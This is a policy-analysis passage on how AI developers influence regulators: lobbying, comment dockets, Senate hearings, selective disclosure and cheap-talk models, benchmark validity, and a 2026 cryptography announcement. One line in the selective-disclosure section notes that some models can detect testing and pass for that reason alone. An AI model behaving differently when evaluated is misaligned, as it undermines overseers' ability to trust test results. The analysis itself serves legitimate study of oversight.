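A super PAC is an American political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Birhane and colleagues cite a New York Times report from August 2025 on $200 million in pledges to new super PACs that favour the AI industry. They name Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg among the backers. The pledged total exceeds everything that Washington lobbyists earned from AI in 2025, though donors may not have kept every pledge.

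The best-known of these groups is Leading the Future. In April 2026 it backed five House Democrats, a sign that it planned to spend on both parties, according to Chalfant (2026) in *Debatable*. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all begun political spending by then. These companies want different rules, so their spending probably does not all support the same policies.

Election spending can influence politicians without persuading them. A politician who expects a well-funded group to attack them may quietly drop a bill without leaving a record of the reason, so researchers can underestimate the group's influence. They can also overestimate it if they count how many of its candidates win. Suppose a super PAC backs 20 candidates who each already have a 90% chance of winning. About 18 will win even if its advertisements have no effect, and the group can then claim a 90% success rate. To measure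 its influence, a researcher would need to look at close races, or at how politicians voted before and after the group began to spend.

### Evidence sent to regulators

Wendy Wagner warned that companies can overload officials with technical comments on proposed rules. Tran and colleagues tested whether that was happening with AI.

The researchers found 40 dockets (public files of comments) on AI at ten agencies, with 13,698 comments. They excluded attachments shorter than two pages and near-identical letters from mass campaigns, among other things, which left 2,664 comments. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited and checked its work against a sample they had labelled by hand.

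A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a university comment of the same length cited nearly ten. The table compares each type of commenter with businesses, so a value of 2 means twice as many citations as in a business comment of equal length.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | about 8 | 1.2 |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
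| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Businesses | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Some of these differences could be due to chance, including those involving legal sources in comments from universities and government bodies. But the overall gap between businesses and the four groups above them is clear. Businesses mostly cited websites, a category that ranges from news stories to technical reports on a company's own site.

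Trade associations, which often speak for businesses, cited laws and government documents much more often than individual companies did. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which companies rely on informal sources and their associations make the legal case. Counting only companies' comments would therefore understate what the industry as a whole sends to regulators.

The researchers had expected businesses to cite themselves especially often, since food companies had done so in public health consultations. About half of the business comments did contain a self-citation, but so did many others. If self-citation is a way to capture regulators, campaigners and academics use it too. Of the 779 organisations in this part of the study, 38 made 55% of all self-citations: 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations.

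When businesses cited their own research papers, 64% of those citations were to preprints, which have not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38% when universities cited theirs. Preprints are normal in AI research and made up 42% of all the research that commenters cited, so this is not a sign of bad science. But officials who rely on a company's own papers will often be reading work that has not been peer reviewed.

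Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture. Businesses do not supply more formal evidence than other commenters or cite themselves at a distinctive rate. The researchers add that the industry has big advantages elsewhere, in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony.

Their conclusion is reasonable for citations, but it does not rule out the problem Wagner feared, which was volume. Comparing comments of equal length removes much of the difference in volume. If a company sends 100 pages with 40 references and a university sends 10 pages with 10 references, the university cites more per page, but the official still has ten times as much to read from the company. Businesses also submitted 709 of the 2,664 comments, more than any other group.

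Citations also don't capture a developer's most important advantage, information that nobody else has. A company can describe unpublished test results without citing anything, or leave out the bad ones, and neither would show up in this study.

### Issue advocates and honest brokers

Tran and colleagues use terms from the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr.'s *The Honest Broker* (2007) to describe how commenters use evidence. An issue advocate supports a particular policy and uses evidence to narrow the choice towards it. An honest broker sets out a wider range of policies and the evidence on each.

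Suppose an official wants to stop criminals from using AI to break into hospital computers. An issue advocate might argue for mandatory tests of AI models before release and cite supporting studies. An honest broker would also cover legal liability, better hospital security and the option of doing nothing, and would explain what is known about each. Pielke also describes a science arbiter, who would answer a factual question, such as how often a model succeeds at such attacks, without discussing policy.

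The researchers classify businesses as issue advocates because businesses cite little and seem to rely on their status and experience. They regard civil society groups as honest brokers because these groups cite many kinds of sources, and they think universities and government bodies are closer to science arbiters.

This is the weakest part of the study because, as Tran and colleagues admit, their data do not record which policies a comment supports. A campaign group could cite fifty laws, papers and news stories that all favour a ban and still be an issue advocate, while a company that cites almost nothing could describe four options fairly. To sort commenters into Pielke's roles, someone would have to read what they recommend and check whether they mention evidence against it.

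Being an issue advocate is not dishonest, and officials need to hear what people want. Officials can allow for the bias of a company that openly opposes a rule. They are more likely to be misled by an advocate who claims to be a broker, whether that is a company's research department or a campaign group with a neutral name.

### What senators heard

In 2023 and 2024 a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings called "Oversight of AI". The witnesses included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed about 15 hours of testimony and identified three beliefs that industry witnesses promoted and senators took up.

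One belief was that AI will bring enormous benefits. At the first hearing, Altman said that OpenAI's tools might one day help with climate change and cancer, but that its current systems could not yet do so. At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, spoke of AI's "enormously productive uses" and mentioned curing cancer, but did not repeat Altman's qualification.

Witnesses and senators also treated AI as inevitable. William Dally of Nvidia said the genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Blumenthal thought a pause would not happen because companies were in a gold rush. The third belief, which Leach calls AI nationalism, was that American companies build technology with American values and that heavy regulation would be foreign to those values. Rijul Gupta, who runs the company Deep Media, warned senators against China's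 state-driven approach.

Leach argues that these beliefs led senators to neglect present harms and to see strong limits on AI as unrealistic. The quotations show that senators and executives talked about AI in similar ways, but not that the senators got this language from the executives. Booker made the genie remark at the first hearing, and Dally did not testify until the third. Blumenthal's gold rush remark was also partly a complaint that there were no rules and too few people to enforce them, which a company opposed to regulation is unlikely to want a senator to say.

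The witnesses were also more varied than the paper suggests. Leach writes that participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry and counts ten industry representatives out of sixteen. But the paper's own list has 21 witnesses, with only eight listed simply as members of the technology industry. Five others had mixed or past ties to it, including Yoshua Bengio, who later campaigned for SB 1047, and William Saunders, who had left OpenAI and testified at a hearing for insiders.

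News coverage may give companies even more prominence than the hearings did. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of AI coverage in the New York Times, in which technology companies supplied 67% of the quotations and civil society groups 6%. Part of that gap is natural, since reporters usually quote a company when they write about its new product. Still, politicians who learn about AI from the news will hear much more from the companies that make it than from critics.

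Leach worked alone and illustrated each belief with selected quotations. Counting how often each group of witnesses expressed each belief, and how often senators disagreed with it, would give better evidence of influence.

### Safety work as an argument against rules

Companies can also use their safety work to influence the law. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, describe two ways to do this, drawing on the legal scholar Tim Wu's work on file-sharing software. A company can design its technology so that an existing law is harder to apply (avoidance), or use the technology to argue for a different law (change).

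Their examples of avoidance mostly concern privacy. In 2018 Google and Mastercard agreed to combine encrypted data, which let Google check whether people who saw an advertisement online later bought the product in a shop. Google said neither side could see the other's identifiable information. The encryption may well have protected customers from some kinds of snooping, but it also gave the companies an argument that privacy laws, which usually cover identifiable data, did not apply.

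Evaluations are the main example of change. Anthropic and OpenAI both say that the science of testing AI is young. In a 2024 letter about SB 1047, Amodei called this "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yet under its safety policy, Anthropic uses such tests to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, and the policy calls them a source of "strong evidence". Yew and Judge see a loop in which companies present evaluations as good enough for voluntary promises but too immature for a law, and the remedy is always more research, which companies help to fund.

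A fair answer to part of this is that a company can correct a faulty test in its own policy within days, while a legislature might take years to amend a law. Zoe Lofgren, who was not selling a model, also thought that testing was too immature for SB 1047. But Casper and colleagues pointed out that immature science is no reason to oppose process regulation.

Safety methods can also reassure officials more than they should. Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, trains a model partly on AI feedback based on written principles. According to Yew and Judge, documents from the European Parliament's archive unit said the method "ensures" the model follows its rules. No training method can guarantee that. If officials take the name of a technique as proof that it works, they may see less need to supervise the system themselves.

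Yew and Judge use chosen cases to show that companies point to encryption, evaluations and alignment methods when arguing to legislators against regulation, which is easy to confirm from public letters. It is less clear how much difference these arguments make, because Yew and Judge do not count how often they succeed. They also do not claim that the methods fail to protect people, or that companies always develop them to avoid regulation.

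### Did any of this change a rule?

American lobbying budgets, comments and testimony are well documented in the public record, as are the letters companies send to legislators. Private meetings are poorly documented, and so are decisions politicians make out of fear of campaign spending. Even for the well-documented activities, the effect on the law is usually unproved.

According to Tran and colleagues, early studies of public comments in other industries found little sign that businesses had disproportionate influence on federal rules, but later studies with more data found that they did. Tran and colleagues also cite a 2026 study of 854 federal rules by Alexander Love, which found that agencies made no change to the binding text about two-thirds of the times they cited a comment. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups and then rejected them, apparently to make the rule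 easier to defend in court. Counting how often an agency mentions a company would therefore overestimate the company's influence.

Researchers cannot yet run the same test properly on AI, because many of the dockets that Tran and colleagues studied have not led to a regulation and so have no final text to compare with what the companies wanted.

The EU's AI Act, a binding law, offers a more promising case. In 2021 Google asked the EU to make clear that the Act did not cover open-source software, whose code anyone may use and modify. The final Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences. Yew and Judge present this as a request that the EU granted, and the order of events fits. But the exemption does not cover high-risk systems, so Google did not get everything it asked for. Universities and volunteer programmers also publish open-source software, and legislators could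 have wanted to protect them even if Google had not asked.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI might be a better test of company influence. Birhane and colleagues report that the drafters, with industry taking part, weakened the code at each stage until protections for human rights became optional. Because the code went through several drafts, a researcher could match each change to the submissions and meetings just before it, and check whether anyone besides the companies had asked for it. American lobbying reports would not allow this, because they give only total spending and a list of topics for each quarter.

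## How can a developer mislead without saying anything false?

A developer can mislead without lying by publishing only the tests its model passed, making claims too vague for anyone to check, or publicising other people's honest studies only when the results suit it. Economists and philosophers have built simple mathematical models of these tactics that help explain when an official can see through them.

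### Publishing only the good results

Selective disclosure means publishing favourable results and leaving out the others. It has become easier in AI. Developers shared most of their code, models and methods before 2020, but Casper and colleagues point out that they have been more selective since.

Suppose a safe model passes a test 90% of the time and an unsafe one passes it 30% of the time. Before any testing, an official thinks a given model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

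If the developer announces one test in advance and the model passes, the official should be 75% confident that the model is safe. Out of 100 safe models and 100 unsafe ones, 90 safe and 30 unsafe models would pass, so 90 of the 120 passing models, or 75%, would be safe.

Now suppose the developer runs five independent tests and publishes a single pass, regardless of the other results. A safe model is almost certain to pass at least one test, but an unsafe one also has an 83% chance of doing so (1 − 0.7⁵). The published pass should therefore raise the official's confidence that the model is safe only from 50% to about 55%. An official who doesn't know about the other four tests will still raise it to 75%.

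If the developer publishes all five results, the official learns much more.

| Passes out of five, all published | Chance that the model is safe |
|---|---|
| 5 | 99.6% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 3 | 36% |
| 2 | 3% |
| 1 | 0.1% |

A developer whose model passed four tests and failed one should want to publish the failure too, because the full record is more convincing than a single pass.

The example assumes the tests are independent. Some models can detect when they are being tested, and such a model might pass all five tests for that reason alone. Five passes would then provide little more evidence than one.

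### Treating silence as bad news

An official who knows about all five tests and expects the developer to publish every pass should be much more skeptical when the developer publishes only one. The four missing results must be failures, so the chance that the model is safe is 0.1%.

The economist Paul Milgrom showed in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) that this kind of suspicion can force people to disclose what they know. He modelled a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and earns more when the buyer buys more. The salesman may conceal any of the data but cannot misreport them. The buyer assumes the worst about anything left out, so the salesman's best strategy is to reveal everything that matters to the purchase.

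To see why, imagine 100 developers whose models each get a different score from 1 to 100 on a safety test. If officials assume that developers who don't publish their scores average about 50, every developer with a higher score gains by publishing. The rest then average about 25, so those above 25 publish too. This continues until only the developer with the lowest score has no reason to publish.

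Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker thinks strategically, knows which facts are relevant and knows what the interested party wants. Under those conditions, a suspicious official can get the relevant information from a single company.

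The argument works only if the official can check the claims and knows what the company could have disclosed. Milgrom acknowledged that the original model is extreme in this respect, because the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". An official reading a system card usually can't verify that. If nobody outside the company knows that it ran four more tests, leaving them out of the card won't look like withholding information.

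Assuming the worst anyway would be unfair to some developers. One company may have run a single test and published it, while another ran five and hid four, and their reports could look identical. A company may also have a decent reason to keep a result private, for instance if publishing it would help someone build a weapon. Because some companies have innocent reasons for leaving results out, others can leave out bad results without standing out.

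Officials also have limited time. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few pieces of the salesman's data, and the salesman shows the most favourable ones. The buyer knows this and allows for it, but still learns less than from the full set.

A developer could therefore publish everything in a 300-page report and still benefit from choosing what goes in the two-page summary. In the five-test example, an official with time to read one result should be only 55% confident after reading a pass that the developer picked, but 75% confident if the official picked the result at random. Officials should choose for themselves which results to examine.

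### Claims that nobody can check

Some of what developers tell officials can't be verified, such as a chief executive's private opinion of how dangerous next year's models will be. Economists call unverifiable statements that carry no penalty "cheap talk". According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most theoretical work on communication assumes either that people can withhold information but not lie, as in Milgrom's model, or that they can say anything.

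*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of cheap talk. In the model, an expert knows a fact that a decision maker does not, and wants a somewhat different decision from the one the decision maker would choose. Crawford and Sobel proved that the expert can credibly report only a range in which the fact lies. The closer the expert's interests are to the decision maker's, the more the expert can convey.

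To apply this to AI, suppose the facts determine how permissive the rules should be, on a scale from 0 (the strictest rules) to 1 (no rules), with every value equally likely. The official wants the rules to match the facts, but the developer wants them 0.05 more permissive.

The official can't trust a precise claim. If the official believed every number, a developer who knew the right answer was 0.35 would say 0.40 and get what it wanted. The official could subtract 0.05 from every claim, but then the developer would overstate the answer by 0.10.

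Vague claims can survive, because a developer can exaggerate them only by a large step. With a bias of 0.05, at most three messages are credible:

- The facts lie between 0 and 0.13, and the official sets the rules at 0.07.
- The facts lie between 0.13 and 0.47, and the official sets the rules at 0.30.
- The facts lie between 0.47 and 1, and the official sets the rules at 0.73.

Suppose a developer knows that the right answer is 0.10 but would like to get 0.15. An honest report leads to 0.07, while claiming the middle range leads to 0.30. The developer tells the truth because 0.07 is closer to 0.15. The first range ends at 0.13 because the two reports are equally attractive to the developer when that is the right answer.

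Jiang (2025) gives a formula for these boundaries in the lecture slides *Module 4*. If *b* is the bias and *a*₁ is the first boundary, then boundary number *i* is *i* × *a*₁ + 2*i*(*i* − 1)*b*, and the last boundary must equal 1. With three messages and a bias of 0.05, 3*a*₁ + 0.6 = 1, so *a*₁ is about 0.13 and the second boundary is about 0.47. With four messages, *a*₁ would have to be negative, so a fourth message is impossible.

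The most reassuring message is also the vaguest, covering more than half the scale. For example, a developer might say that a model is "safe enough for release". That can be true and still leave the official unable to tell whether the model barely deserves release or is almost harmless.

The next table gives results for other levels of bias. The typical error is the square root of the official's average squared error.

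| Developer's bias | Most messages possible | Range of the most reassuring message | Official's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.74 to 1 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.47 to 1 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 to 1 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.29 |

When the developer's bias is 0.25 or more, the official learns nothing from what it says. But a slightly biased developer is still worth listening to. At a bias of 0.05, listening cuts the official's typical error from 0.29 to 0.13.

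This also hurts developers. If the facts justify 0.95, the developer cannot credibly say so, and the official settles on 0.73. A company with a very safe model should therefore want tests that outsiders can verify, even though it would prefer lax rules.

These results assume that there is one developer, one official and one question, and that the official knows the size of the developer's bias. They also assume that both sides reason perfectly, that each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from the outcome it wants, that lying carries no penalty, and that neither side can commit in advance to a way of reporting or responding. Even under these assumptions, three messages is only the maximum, because there is always another stable outcome in which the official ignores everything the developer says. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes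 in the original proof, but the theorem stands.

Jiang thinks the assumption that lying carries no penalty may fit managers' earnings forecasts, which American law partly shields from lawsuits, better than other company disclosures. A developer's forecast about future AI is similarly hard to punish, but a false statement about a test the developer has already run could ruin its reputation if an employee exposed it.

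The result can also change when there is more than one question. In *Lecture 4*, Wolitzky (2024) describes a seller with two goods who wants to sell one and doesn't care which. The seller therefore has no reason to lie about which is better, and an honest answer raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Likewise, an official may learn more by asking a developer which of two dangers is worse than by asking whether its model is dangerous. But Wolitzky doubts that such results are robust, because even a slight preference between the goods could determine what the seller says. A developer might well name the danger that is cheaper to fix, even if the other is worse.

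### Promoting other people's honest studies

A company can mislead officials without doing any research of its own, by showing them only the studies by other people that suit it. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) presents a computer model of this tactic, which tobacco companies had used.

In the model, scientists compare an old treatment that works 50% of the time with a new one that is slightly better. At first, they don't know whether the new treatment is slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, those who think it is better try it on some patients and share the results with some or all of their colleagues. Everyone then updates their beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence.

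Policymakers run no experiments. They start out sceptical of the new treatment and hear from some of the scientists. They also hear from a propagandist, who sees every study and passes on only those in which the new treatment did badly. The propagandist invents no results and does not influence the scientists.

Weatherall and colleagues ran the simulation up to 1,000 times for each combination of settings, with 4 to 50 scientists and 1 to 1,000 patients per study. In many settings, the scientists all became more than 99% confident in the better treatment while the policymakers became almost certain that it was worse. Without the propagandist, policymakers in the same settings usually formed accurate beliefs.

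Suppose, for example, that the new treatment works 55% of the time and that 20 scientists each try it on ten patients. Each study's score is its successes minus its failures, which is all that matters to a Bayesian reader in this model. The average score is +1, but about 26% of the studies will, by chance, have more failures than successes. The propagandist can therefore expect to find about five such studies, with a combined score of about −16.

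An official who hears from 10 of the scientists gets +10 from them and −16 from the propagandist, for a total of −6, and so moves towards the false belief. If the official hears from all 20, the total is +4, and the official slowly moves towards the truth. In the simulations, policymakers also did better when they listened to more scientists.

Part of the harm comes from double counting, because the official may receive the same unlucky study from both its author and the propagandist. In the rough calculation, an official who heard from ten scientists and spotted the repeats would get only about −8 from the propagandist, and would move towards the truth. When Weatherall and colleagues removed double counting from their simulations, the propagandist had less influence but the pattern was similar.

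### Why small studies help the propagandist

A small study is more likely than a large one to give a misleading result by chance. If a treatment works 55% of the time, about 26% of ten-patient studies will have more failures than successes, compared with 13% of 100-patient studies and less than 0.1% of 1,000-patient studies.

If the 20 scientists each treat 100 patients instead of ten, their studies score +10 on average. The propagandist's selection still totals about −16, so an official needs to hear from only two of the scientists to outweigh it.

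More research does not necessarily solve the problem. If officials have time to listen to only five scientists, adding another 50 gives the propagandist more studies to choose from whose results are misleading by chance, while the officials still hear from only five scientists.

Weatherall and colleagues also modelled a propagandist who pays for new studies and publishes only the favourable ones. A company that can afford to treat 1,000 patients would do best to run 1,000 studies of one patient each. The treatment would fail in about 450 of them, and by publishing only those, the company could make it look as if the treatment never worked. A single study of all 1,000 patients would almost certainly give the right answer and leave the company with nothing favourable to publish. No journal would accept 1,000 one-patient studies, but 100 studies of ten patients each would help the company for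 the same reason.

The same reasoning applies to AI tests. A developer that runs many sessions of ten dangerous questions each will get some in which its model happens to refuse all ten. Luck has much less effect on the result of a single session of 1,000 questions.

Sharing other people's studies is often more effective, cheaper and harder to detect than paying for new ones. A company can also combine the two by funding independent researchers whose usual methods favour its product. Weatherall and colleagues cite work by Holman and Bruner on drugs meant to prevent heart failure. Companies funded studies that tested whether the drugs corrected irregular heartbeats, and the studies found that they did. Later studies that counted deaths found that the drugs substantially increased them. An AI developer might likewise fund researchers who count how often a model refuses harmful requests, but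 not those who investigate whether people come to harm.

The policymakers in the simulations are rather easy to fool because they never suspect that anyone has selected the evidence, whereas Milgrom's buyer suspects everything. Real officials are probably somewhere in between, and they can also read broad reviews such as the *International AI Safety Report*. The simulations show that selective sharing can mislead even people who reason correctly from what they see, but not how often it has done so. Weatherall and colleagues rely on historical evidence for their view that selective sharing delayed tobacco regulation.

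### What officials can do about it

Registering tests in advance addresses the main weakness in Milgrom's argument. Before running a safety test, the developer would tell a regulator, or record in a public register, what the test is, how many runs are planned and what counts as a pass. Officials would then know which results to expect and could treat a missing one as bad news. The FDA's records served this purpose for antidepressants by showing which trials had gone unpublished.

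A developer could get around a register of tests by trying a test privately first and registering it only if the model passed. It could also register only easy tests. Inspectors could look for private trial runs in the company's computer logs, but checking whether a test measures anything useful is a separate job.

Developers test their models constantly during training, and registering every test would be a pointless burden. A narrower rule would require developers to register only the tests they intend to use as evidence of safety. Officials would give little weight to a pass on an unregistered test, for the reason the 55% figure illustrates.

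Publishing every registered result would also make it harder for a propagandist to mislead people with selected studies, since anyone could compare them with the full set. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that scientists combine small studies before publishing them, and that funders pay for a few large ones. Some details of a model's biological weapons tests should stay secret, but the developer could still publish that it ran the tests and whether the model passed, and give the details to the regulator.

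Officials can also listen to experts with opposing interests. Milgrom and Roberts found that if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition between them can reduce or even eliminate the decision maker's need for prior knowledge and suspicion. Each side has a reason to reveal what the other leaves out. Two developers who both want lenient rules won't reveal each other's omissions, however much they compete for customers. A campaign group might, but only if it can get the facts, and the most important ones are often in the developers' files.

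Opposed experts help less when nobody can check their claims. Lu (2017) studied this kind of communication, called cheap talk, with several experts who may observe the facts imperfectly, and found that they still convey only part of what they know. But consulting experts with small biases in opposite directions is still worthwhile. A campaigner who wants a ban regardless of the facts is no more informative than a company that always opposes rules.

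Giving the two sides equal time can mislead policymakers. Weatherall and colleagues tested this by replacing the propagandist with a "fair" journalist, who reports one study for each side in every round. American broadcasters had a similar rule, the Fairness Doctrine, from 1949 to 1987. Policymakers who relied on the fair journalist still moved towards the truth, but never faster, and often much more slowly, than those who saw two studies picked at random. A legislative committee that invites one witness from each side could make the same mistake. It should use the witnesses to find evidence it might have missed, and judge all the evidence together instead of counting witnesses.

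Campaigners and evaluators can also present evidence selectively. *Strategic Argumentation* gives the examples of academics who do this with their results and journalists who leave out unfavourable facts about a candidate they like. A campaign group may want to alarm its donors, and an evaluator may get more attention for reporting that a model failed a test than for reporting that it passed.

Selective reporting of the five tests can also make a model look less safe than it is. If a group announces one test in advance and the model fails, the chance that the model is safe falls from 50% to 12.5%. If the group runs five tests and publishes one failure regardless of the other results, the chance falls only to 29%, because even a safe model fails at least one of five tests about 41% of the time. Campaigners who want officials to believe their results should therefore register their tests in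 advance too.

Selective reporting matters less when the claim is absolute. If a developer says that nobody can get its model to explain how to make a nerve agent, one genuine success proves it wrong, even if the tester failed 999 times before. But if the developer says only that this happens rarely, officials need to know about the 999 failures.

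## How can a policymaker assess a developer's claim?

Officials can rarely repeat a developer's tests, but they can check whether the tests support the developer's claims. In the Stanford HAI policy brief *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) suggest asking what exactly the developer is claiming, what it tested, and whether the two match.

### Matching the claim to the test

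Some claims are about things a tester can measure directly, such as how often a model gets sums right. Salaudeen and colleagues call these criteria. Others are about abstract qualities, such as intelligence, which they call constructs. If a company says its model can replace a calculator, testing it on a long list of sums will show whether that is true. If the company says its model is intelligent, it also has to explain why doing well on a test is a sign of intelligence.

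Salaudeen and colleagues' main example is GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs answer only 65% of them correctly. Some developers present a high score as proof of graduate-level reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues compared three claims that someone might base on such a score.

| Claim about the model | Does a high GPQA score support it? | What further evidence would help |
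|---|---|---|
| It can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in three sciences | Mostly | Guidance on how to interpret the score |
| It can answer graduate-level questions across specialised fields | Only in part | Other fields, such as medicine and engineering, and questions without a list of answers |
| It can reason at graduate level in general | Largely not | Other kinds of reasoning, such as logic puzzles, and a comparison with real graduate exams |

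They describe these ratings as subjective, and another expert might rate the second claim more favorably. But the third claim clearly goes far beyond what the test measures. The talk *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* makes the same point with a model that scores 87% on GPQA. One customer may want to know whether the model can write a research paper, and another whether it can help with school homework, but GPQA doesn't test either ability.

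An unsupported claim can still be true. In 2025 Salaudeen and colleagues warned against concluding from success at Mathematical Olympiad problems that a model reasons like an expert mathematician. By December 2026 AI models had solved century-old mathematics problems, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, which is much better evidence of mathematical ability than success in a competition for high school students. The warning was sound at the time, but an official would have been badly wrong to conclude from it that AI was poor at mathematics.

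The brief concentrates on what models can do, but it describes the method as working for claims about risk too. Suppose a developer says its model refuses to help people make weapons, and reports that the model refused all 300 requests in a test. The claim covers anyone who asks, however they phrase the request. If the test consisted of 300 blunt requests in English, it provides little evidence of how the model would respond to a patient person who disguises the question.

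The test doesn't even prove that the model always refuses blunt requests. When a tester sees no failures, a rough upper limit on the failure rate is three divided by the number of attempts, so after 300 refusals in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. If people made a million such requests, the model might comply with as many as 10,000.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities nobody can observe directly, such as personality. A driving theory exam has low construct validity as a test of safe driving if reckless people can easily pass it by memorising the handbook.

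In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in AI benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. They selected 445 papers from 46,114 at six leading conferences, and 29 experts reviewed them. Each selected paper introduced a benchmark for language models or substantially changed one.

About 78% of the papers defined the quality they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Safety tests often have this problem because researchers don't agree on what "harmlessness" means. A model could therefore pass one company's test of harmlessness and fail another's even if neither company made a mistake.

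Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12% took all their questions from easily available data. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger with a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with on paper, so a model's score doesn't predict how well it will do with large ones.

Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. A model that scores 87% on 448 questions could easily have scored three points more or less on a different set of equally hard questions, so if a company advertises a two-point lead on a test like GPQA, that lead may be luck. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

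These percentages are approximate, because when two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers only published benchmarks up to 2024. Developers base many of their safety claims on private tests, which may be better or worse, and outsiders can't tell which.

Salaudeen and colleagues want the government to make developers state which claims their tests support, and why, before anyone uses a system in a critical field such as health care. This seems to require little extra work, since a company should already know why it chose a test. They point out that poor tests can reassure officials about a dangerous system or lead them to restrict a safe one.

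### Questions about the source

A well-designed test can still mislead if the people reporting it choose which results to show. A policymaker should ask who paid for the work, what access the testers had, whether they could publish unfavorable results, what they left out, and what would prove the claim wrong.

Payment is a reason for caution, as the drug trials showed, but access and the freedom to publish often matter more. A paid tester with full access and the right to publish is probably more useful than an unpaid tester with neither, so officials shouldn't just count the good and bad answers.

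To find out what a company left out, officials can ask for a list of every test it ran to support the claim. In models of selective disclosure, one published pass is weak evidence without that list, because the company may have withheld tests it failed.

The last question shows whether the company has claimed anything definite. A single tester could disprove the claim that a skilled person with 40 hours cannot get round a certain safeguard, but no specific result would disprove the claim that a model is "safe enough". The company should commit to its answer before the test, because afterwards it can say that the tester was unusually skilled.

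### A claim of danger: the cryptography announcement

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

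An announcement like this makes a company's models look powerful, and Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public. But the companies have a good reason for secrecy, since a published method could help criminals and foreign governments. The public therefore had to rely on officials who had seen more than the companies published.

On 2 December, three US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography "currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He did not name the discoverers. Two days later, OpenAI and Anthropic said that the American announcement referred to their findings.

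The British confirmation is valuable because Whitehouse's agency doesn't sell AI models, has people who understand cryptography, and would look foolish if the discovery turned out to be nothing. The public can be fairly confident that somebody has found a real weakness in algorithms now in use.

Whitehouse's description of the attack as new and valid does not show the public how serious the weakness is. Suppose the fastest computer would need 11 trillion years to break a code. A new attack that worked 250 times faster would still take 44 billion years, while an attack that took a week would be a disaster. Whitehouse could truthfully have described either attack this way.

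The public also doesn't know how the British agency checked. Whitehouse said the agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. There have been two checks only if the agency's experts worked through the mathematics themselves instead of relying on the American analysis. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet security company Cloudflare, also vouched for the news, saying that Cloudflare had received a briefing and that it was "a big deal" (LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists*). His support adds little if the briefing came from the same people.

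For AI policy, the most important missing information is how much of the work the models did. The companies say that their researchers found the weaknesses while testing models. An expert might have spent months guiding the model, or an amateur might be able to get the same result with one request. The second case would be a much stronger argument for restricting such models, but the confirmation doesn't show which case is true.

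Outsiders have had to guess at the danger from the tone of official statements. The software developer Filippo Valsorda told the Wall Street Journal that the NSA's statement was "not business as usual", in an article that Hindustan Times carried as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The NSA spoke of a "significant threat" and told operators of the most sensitive American networks to immediately speed up their move to the new standards, while the British agency kept its existing timetable, which gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. That will cost them money, so they probably believe what they say about the danger.

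*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that the Trump administration had asked them to pause this work. The article does not name its sources for this, so officials who were not part of the discussions can't assess the report any better than they can assess the announcement.

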